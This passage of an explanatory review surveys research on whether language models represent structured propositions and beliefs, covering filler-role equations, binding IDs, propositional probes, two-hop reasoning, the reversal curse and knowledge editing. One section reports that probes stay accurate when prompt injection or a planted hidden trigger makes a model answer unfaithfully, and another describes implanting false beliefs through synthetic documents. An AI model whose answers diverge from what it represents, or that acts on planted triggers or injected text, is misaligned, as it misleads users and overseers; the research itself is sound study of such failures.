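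How well the equation fits depends on which roles it uses, not just on how many adjustable numbers it has. When each letter's role was the pair of letters on either side of it, which allows 729 roles, the equation did worse than it did with the 21 roles counted from both ends. The structure the method finds also depends on what the network's task requires. When the researchers trained networks to alphabetize lists, a task for which the original order doesn't matter, the control that ignored order worked quite well.

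### Seven language models

The researchers then tried DISCOVER on Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so they had to choose one that might represent a whole sentence. They chose the vector at the full stop, because the full stop is the first token after all the words.

They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it did so perfectly for all seven models at every layer they tested. It was also perfect when they replaced the vector with the equation's output, using subject, verb and object as the roles. A code that ignored word order would be identical for "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy", so the network would reconstruct only around half of all the possible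 sentences correctly.

Sentences with several clauses and lists of three to five nouns were harder. The network usually reproduced more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences word for word from the models' own vectors. It did about as well on the lists with the equation's vectors, and better on the complex sentences, often by a wide margin. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71% with the model's own vectors and 96% with the equation's.

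For these complex sentences, positions counted from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles. The full stop's vector therefore seems to record mainly word order, which is less than representing the proposition. A tape recording also preserves word order, and sentences with different word orders can express the same proposition, as "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" do.

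### What GPT-OSS does with the structure

A separate network reconstructed those sentences, so the results don't show whether the language models themselves use the structure. To find out, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three sentence transformations, such as changing the tense. In each problem, they replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers with the equation's output, except those for the instructions and examples at the start, which were the same for every problem.

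With its own vectors, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the sentences it had to turn into the passive, and over 96% on each of the other tasks. With the equation's vectors, its accuracy on each task differed by an average of at most 2.36 percentage points. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to include information about that token and all the earlier ones. The control that ignored order did worse on all six tasks.

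Because a tensor product representation is a sum, researchers can subtract one part and add another. Given "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the code for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and add the code for "clever" describing the object. The model then behaves as if it had been given "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". When the task was to change a sentence's tense, edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time. Edits that moved a relative clause such as "who recommended the astronauts" succeeded 95.8% of the time. The average success rate for 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks was 90.3%.

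When the researchers edited only the vectors at a word's own position, and not the traces it had left in later tokens, swapping the word for another worked nearly as well as before, but moving it to a new role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its role across the sentence.

These edits may change only a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that both move an adjective from fifth position to eighth. One edit moves "popular" from the tutor to the librarian in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", and the other does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If the edits changed only word position, each should also work on the other's sentence.

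Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were made for. On the other sentence in the pair, they worked at most 7% of the time when the sentences had prepositional phrases, like those about the dancer. But when the sentences had relative clauses, they sometimes worked in over half of the cases. So GPT-OSS responds to grammatical structure, though in some sentences the edits don't cleanly separate structure from word order.

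### Pairings the equation had not seen

The equation might still have learned a separate code for each combination, such as "scientist as subject", without using what the combinations share. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues held back some combinations when fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include sentences in which someone helped the scientist but none in which the scientist helped anyone. They then used the fitted equation to predict the model's vectors for sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

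If the model stored each pairing as an unrelated item, the other sentences about scientists wouldn't help, and the equation could do no better than assigning the leftover words to the leftover positions at random. With three of each, a random assignment is right one time in six. The equation did much better than that for the full stops of all seven models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

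This result comes closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since it suggests that the code for "scientist as subject" shares a part with the code for "scientist as object". However, the sentences were held back only when fitting the equation. The language models' training data presumably included scientists in both positions many times. The result therefore shows that familiar combinations share parts, but not that a model can form a combination absent from its training data.

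### Whether the networks are symbol systems

The experimenter has to supply the roles, and a bad guess produces a bad fit even if the network has some other structure. A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. For example, an equation with positions counted from both ends would fit a network that counted only from the left, because it includes all the information the network has and more. McCoy and colleagues add that the method describes finished representations, not how a network computes them, and they don't claim that any model multiplies fillers by roles.

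Also, a simple program could do all the tasks perfectly. Much ordinary language is less regular, so the structure might be less tidy there.

These results support Fodor and Pylyshyn only in part. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's intermediate view, limitivism, on which networks approximate symbol systems without being exactly like them. One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because some edits could also fail if the code were exact but the equation had estimated it slightly wrong. The results on complex sentences are better evidence. There, the reconstructing network improved from 71% with the models' own vectors to 96% with the equation's cleaner ones, even though it had trained only on the models' vectors. The most natural explanation is that it had learned to rely on a structure that was present in the models'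 vectors but mixed with something else. That could be noise or information about how words affect one another that a strict symbol system would miss.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why thinkers have to be systematic. Showing that a network can learn structure from text written by systematic people doesn't fully answer that question, since different text might have taught it something else. This is an objection to connectionism as a theory of the human mind, but a particular model can have structured representations even if it could have turned out differently.

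### Tags that link people to places

A model also has to connect words in different parts of a text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies short passages which say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand and not with France. This connection can't be stored in the model's weights, because Alice and Bob are invented for the passage.

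They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, called a binding ID. The vector for "Alice" is the sum of a part for Alice and a part for the first tag, and the vector for "France" is the sum of a part for France and a part for the same tag. Bob and Thailand get the second tag. When someone asks about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same tag as his. Addition failed for "cats chase dogs", but it is enough here because each word keeps its own vector, which includes its tag.

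To test this, Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of the two countries inside Meta's LLaMA 30b. The model should then pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and so get nearly every question wrong. These are its accuracies over 100 passages:

| Change | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags exchanged | 0% | 3% |
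| People's tags exchanged | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, and the model's accuracy recovered as predicted. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97% or more. Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers altered the word positions encoded in the model, so the model wasn't just matching the nearest name to the nearest country.

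They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but also found a question-answering task for which models used a different mechanism. A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten tasks. It found that looking up a pair by its place in the order works well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also use the identity of the partner (finding Thailand through Bob) and a more direct pointer to the answer. So no single general mechanism does all the binding, though this doesn't count against structured representation.

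### Reading out whole propositions

If a model tags the words that go together, a probe could use the tags to read out complete propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* for contexts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method first identifies the names and occupations from the model's activity at each word. It then matches names to occupations by comparing the words in a part of that activity where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". The output is a list of propositions, here WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

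Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. This makes it less likely that the probes recorded only word order, as the full stops may have done. The probes could output only relations and properties from a fixed list, so they are still far from the running record of beliefs and goals that Chalmers hopes for.

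The probes also stayed accurate when prompt injection, a hidden trigger planted in the model, or gender bias made the model's answers less accurate. For example, a biased model might say that Laura is the nurse while the probes still decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Feng and colleagues conclude that models often give unfaithful answers even though they represent their context faithfully.

Models don't seem to gather all such information in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Probing Llama 3.1 70B did not show that the contents of all the boxes were consistently encoded at the final token. The model may instead leave the information scattered through the text and look up whichever box a question is about. Such a model could answer every question about the boxes without ever having a complete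 record of their contents.

### One structure behind several methods

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that filler-role structure explains why several methods of studying models work. One is the analogy, in which the difference between two vectors carries over to new cases. For example, subtracting the code for the sequence 3 1 0 from the code for 2 1 7 and adding the code for 3 5 0 gives approximately the code for 2 5 7. This is expected if each code is a sum of fillers and roles, because the codes for 3 5 0 and 3 1 0 then differ only in having 5 or 1 in second place, and everything else cancels out.

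A linear probe performs the same kind of calculation as unbinding, so Zhang and McCoy could build a probe for a sentence's subject directly from the fitted equation, without training it on labelled examples. They also derived versions of sparse autoencoders and of activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. These performed about as well as the standard versions.

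The fit was much closer for some models than for others. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the equation explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent whole sentences. For the three language models, Zhang and McCoy report only that it explained over 60%, so nearly 40% may be unexplained. Only three words changed from sentence to sentence, so the unexplained variation must come from how the words affect one another or from errors in the fit.

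### Combinations that fail

If a model's representations have parts, we might expect it to handle any new combination of them. In *Blackbird Language Matrices*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested grammatical combinations with puzzles based on IQ tests. In one puzzle, seven sentences vary according to a pattern, from "The computer with the program is broken" to "The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken". The solver has to choose the eighth sentence, "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken", from eight similar options. They conclude that models' representations contain the grammatical information needed for such puzzles, and that systems can solve them by detecting systematic patterns. But they think language models still generalise less well than people.

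McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, and which often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. They suggest that a network may learn structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. An old method for representing words shows how this could happen. It stores one vector per word, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have put its vector in the right place. A model with this limitation would fail Evans's constraint, even if its representations of all the combinations it had learned were built from parts.

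A model can also fail to combine concepts because it represents them too similarly. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angle between a model's vectors for separate concepts to predict which combinations it would get wrong. The model usually combined concepts successfully when their vectors were close to a right angle, and made more mistakes when they pointed in similar directions.

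They propose that this happens because models pack more concepts into their vectors than would fit at right angles, so a small disturbance can turn one concept into another. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), a disturbance must have a length of at least 0.71 to move "cats" as close to "dogs" as to its original position. If "dogs" is instead (0.96, 0.28), a length of 0.14 is enough.

Lu and colleagues found this pattern in small networks that followed commands such as "jump twice", and in language models answering two-step questions and recalling facts in different languages. For instance, they could use the angle between a model's representation of the phrase "the capital of Spain is" and its representation of Spanish to predict whether it would recall the capital when asked in Spanish. This doesn't prove that the angles cause the errors. But the finding fits the idea that models combine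 separate parts, since there would be no reason to expect this pattern of errors from a model that stored every combination as an unrelated item.

### Representing a proposition without believing it

A model that represents "Lyon is in France" as a structure of fillers and roles can represent "Lyon is in Switzerland" in the same way, so the structure alone doesn't mark either one as true.

If a model's code for each sentence is just a sum of fillers in their roles, no linear probe can separate all true sentences from all false ones. Take two true sentences, "Lyon is in France" and "Geneva is in Switzerland", and two false ones, "Lyon is in Switzerland" and "Geneva is in France". The codes of the true pair add up to the same total as those of the false pair, because both pairs contain Lyon and Geneva as subjects and France and Switzerland as places. A linear probe scores a sentence by a weighted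 sum of the numbers in its code, so its scores for the two pairs must also have equal totals. It therefore can't put both true sentences above its threshold and both false ones below.

If truth probes separate sentences like these, the model's vectors must contain information about the whole sentence that the separate parts don't supply. The variation that Zhang and McCoy's equation left unexplained could include this information, though nobody has shown that it reflects whether a sentence is true. A later layer could also compute a sentence's truth from its parts, using a calculation more complicated than a weighted sum.

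Using a structured representation isn't enough for belief either. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a passage when its answers agree with it, but they call this shorthand and don't assume that models have beliefs as people do. One of GPT-OSS's syllogisms included the premise that all gamblers are painters. The model can represent that premise, keep gamblers and painters in the right roles and draw the right conclusion without taking the premise to be true. If it only supposed the premise for the puzzle, it should drop it afterwards, whereas if it believed the premise, it would still rely on it when a user asked where to advertise paint.

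## Whether models combine facts they hold separately

Anyone who believes that Lyon is in France and that France is in Europe should also believe that Lyon is in Europe. A belief set is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from the beliefs in it. Nobody's beliefs are deductively closed, but we would hesitate to say that someone believed the first two facts about Lyon and France if she could never combine them to infer the third.

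Closure is a stricter requirement than consistency because a closed belief set must also include whatever follows from its members. If a model answers that Lyon is in France and that France is in Europe, but gives no answer on whether Lyon is in Europe, its answers are consistent but leave out an obvious conclusion. Researchers look for such failures by asking questions that require two facts, asking about a fact in the reverse direction, and changing one fact in a model to see which other answers change.

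### The compositionality gap

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered both parts of such questions correctly when asked separately but still got the whole question wrong. They called the rate of these failures the compositionality gap. If a model correctly answers both parts of 100 questions but only 60 of the whole questions, its gap is 40%. Questions are excluded if the model gets either part wrong, so a model can lack facts about most songs and still have a small gap.

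In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models. Their widest comparison used four tasks: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The last two models in the table could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering, while the others had to answer immediately.

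| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion-weight version. Reasoning seems to help, although GPT-4o and o4-mini may also differ in ways OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) still found that models answered both parts correctly but the whole question wrongly up to 18% of the time.

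Some of the gap may come from uncertain recall. Khandelwal and Pavlick took each model's most probable answer, so a model could count as knowing a fact with a probability of only 0.6 on the right answer. A coherent subject with a credence of 0.6 in each of two facts can have a credence as low as 0.2 (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) that both are true, so it might reasonably prefer another answer. With a credence of 0.95 in each, the minimum is 0.9, and a wrong answer would be a real failure to combine the facts.

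### Facts that no text mentions together

Correct answers can also mislead, because a model can give one without combining two facts. Articles about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the song with her directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs, always putting the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 pairs.

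The models had learned the separate facts. They did well on the two-step questions when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was about as probable as a random one of the other answers.

The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. But models can still fail with both facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences, which give three people's birth years, state that three others were born in the same years, and ask when one of those others was born. Models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right at best, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were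 added.

Balesni and colleagues also tried mixing invented facts with real ones. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked about the creator of her favourite language without naming it. Across 17 sets of facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions without writing out any steps. Assuming it succeeded only when it knew both facts, its gap (the share of questions it missed despite knowing both) was about 70%. But no text had connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so the successes show that models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one real fact made such a difference.

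### Why the second step fails

A model's layers work in a fixed order. If it finds Lennon in layer 20, it can't use him to look up a fact that only layer 10 can supply. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this explains the failures. The researchers took the activity at the last word of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, which made the model describe what the activity represented. Among the questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, this revealed the bridge entity in 49% of cases, and the entity first appeared around layer 8 of 40 on average. The final answer appeared in the activity at the end of the prompt in 71% of cases, around layer 17.

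If the second lookup starts late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Because any successful choice counted, this figure is an upper limit on what the method could repair.

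Bad timing can't fully explain the failures. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B so that the first fact was stored in its lower layers and the second in higher ones. Even with the facts in the right order, the model did no better than chance.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on small models trained from scratch on invented facts. These models could answer a new two-step question if they had used its second fact in another two-step question during training. Otherwise they failed, even though they knew the fact. The first fact didn't need to have been used in another two-step question.

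Suppose such a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact. Its lower layers find Showing, and its upper layers only turn that into an output word. In a two-step question about Russ, the upper layers receive Hay and have to find Showing themselves, which they have never learned to do. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest that training makes the model's representation of Hay suitable as an answer, but not as the starting point for another lookup.

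If this is right, running the same layers twice should help, because the layers that can look up facts would run again. Zhang and colleagues' models succeeded on all their tests with such a looped design. But their training examples were short strings of symbols, and the benefit may not carry over to ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as language models are trained to do. The existing looped designs answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in a two-step question during training. Their own design improved for a while and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts.

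Models don't always represent the bridge entity when they combine two facts. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, Khandelwal and Pavlick detected the English opposite in its activity first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director there. The model seems to have connected the film with the year directly. If so, correcting its belief about who directed the film might leave its answer about the year unchanged.

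### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model that learns that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* often can't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, with 30 wordings of each that always kept the same order. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time but never the right name, to which it assigned no higher probability than to a random name.

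This happens because models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" strengthens the connection from the composer to his work, but not from the work to the composer, because the model never has to predict the composer from the work. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cites a proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 as training continues, while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

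The problem disappears when the sentence is in the context. The model can then find the question's title, *Abyssal Melodies*, in that sentence and copy the name beside it, instead of recalling the composer from its weights. So the failure doesn't come from an inability to understand that "A is B" implies "B is A".

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem in questions about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but models without such training showed the same pattern. The question about Cruise is now a poor test, because the paper made it famous and newer models have probably been trained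 on text that gives the answer in both directions.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They had some success with training on text in both directions while keeping the words within each name in order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that a change to the training data is enough to overcome it.

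*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that a model represents a thing differently depending on whether that thing is the subject of a sentence or the word to be predicted. This resembles the explanation for why the model could give Hay as an answer but not use Hay as a starting point. If both suggestions are right, the reversal curse and the failure with Hay have a common cause.

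Reversal is also a stranger failure than a missed inference. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" arguably express the same proposition, so the model doesn't need to infer anything new. It seems to have the information for one kind of question and lack it for another. Facts that a model learns in the ordinary way can therefore fail in the same direction as the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower, where a model edited to place the tower in Rome didn't name it when asked about a tower there. The edit may not have been unusual, so that failure is weaker evidence than it seemed that the edit changed something narrower than a belief.

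### Changing one fact

When someone changes her mind about one thing, related beliefs should change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of editing a model's answer for the US president from Biden to Trump. Its answer for the first lady should then change too, but its answers for the capital and the currency should not.

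According to *ChainEdit* (2025), Cohen and colleagues were the first to test such ripple effects systematically. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on their benchmark for AlphaEdit, a leading method that changes selected weights, after each of 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Only 21% of the answers that followed logically from an edit were right. The figure was 48% for questions that start from the edited fact and go on to another, such as where the new president was born, and zero for questions that reach the edited fact in their second step.

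That zero is what we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' explanation, in which the second fact is the one that must appear in two-step questions during training. But all three methods in the comparison scored exactly zero, so the test may have included few questions of this kind or been faulty.

Slow and thorough training works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared AlphaEdit, a persuasive prompt and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, then checked whether its answers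 were consistent with the false temperature.

Both the prompt and the synthetic documents usually changed these answers, but AlphaEdit did not reliably change them. The prompted model often gave up the claim when the researchers told it to rely on common sense or when another model argued with it, while the model trained on documents mostly maintained it. In a separate test with longer reasoning, a Qwen model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

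Training implanted the least plausible claims less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Probes designed to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge succeeded for most claims but failed for the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

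Slocum and colleagues make a good case that training can implant something much like an ordinary belief, but their work is weaker evidence that one belief spreads to others. The description used to generate the training documents included supporting reasons and likely consequences, and the variety of the documents was a major reason the method worked. The model may therefore have read in training that bakeries need stricter safety rules, rather than inferring it from the baking temperature.

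### Whether the belief was there before the writing

Suppose a model writes that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, and then answers that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. It may have believed this all along or formed the belief as it wrote. The philosopher Robert Audi similarly distinguished between beliefs people already have and their readiness to form new ones. If you work out that 17 times 24 is 408, you probably didn't believe it a minute earlier, but you were ready to form the belief.

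The evidence suggests that the model formed its belief about Russ as it wrote. Before it wrote anything, it gave Showing no higher probability than another city, so a stored conclusion does not seem to have influenced its answer. The two facts it combined were already in its weights, since the prompt contained neither. Writing the name also helped, because once "Hay" is on the page, the model can process it like any other word in the context, and the mismatch between answers and starting points no longer matters.

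GPT-4o answered about half of the two-step questions immediately when it knew both parts, so it didn't need to write out the intermediate step for those. It may have combined the facts inside its layers as it answered, or it may have stored the conclusion separately. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both, with some of its circuitry going through the bridge entity and some going straight to the answer.

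For an interpretationist, whether the model has the belief depends largely on how people use it. If the model always reasons before it acts, we can predict what it does by supposing it believes that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. If it has to fill in a form without reasoning, and writes a random city under "spouse's place of birth", the same supposition gives the wrong prediction. Someone who thinks belief requires an internal state could say that the belief begins when the reasoning enters the context, and that it belongs to that instance of the model.

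Comparing a model's immediate answers with a person's considered ones would be unfair. Someone asked where her friend's wife was born may well say the wife's name to herself before answering, and written reasoning lets a model do something similar.

### How much closure belief requires

Believing something can't require believing everything that follows from it. Every belief has endless consequences, and someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. Gilbert Harman argued that even trying to believe every consequence would be unreasonable, because it would clutter our minds with trivialities.

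People also miss simple, useful consequences of their beliefs. David Lewis said he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Nobody concludes from this inconsistency that he had no beliefs about Princeton. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him in different situations and were never all active at once.

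Uncertainty also limits closure. If someone has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, her credence that they are all true should be only about 0.37, so she can reasonably believe each claim without believing the conjunction. Uncertainty doesn't justify failing to combine just two confident beliefs.

Christopher Cherniak proposed a more realistic standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986): a believer must draw some of the appropriate conclusions from its beliefs, but need not draw all of them. A model that combines the facts about Russ and Hay only in writing can meet this standard if it is allowed to write. A model that could never combine them would fail it, at least for those facts.

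Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the reversal curse in their experiment, though people also find it easier to recall things in the order they learned them, and most are slow to recite the alphabet backwards. Someone who has forgotten a composer's name usually still finds it more familiar than a random name when she hears it. The model might also say yes if asked whether Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, because the name then comes first, as it did in training. Such a model seems to have a belief about Uriah Hawthorne but hardly one about *Abyssal Melodies*.
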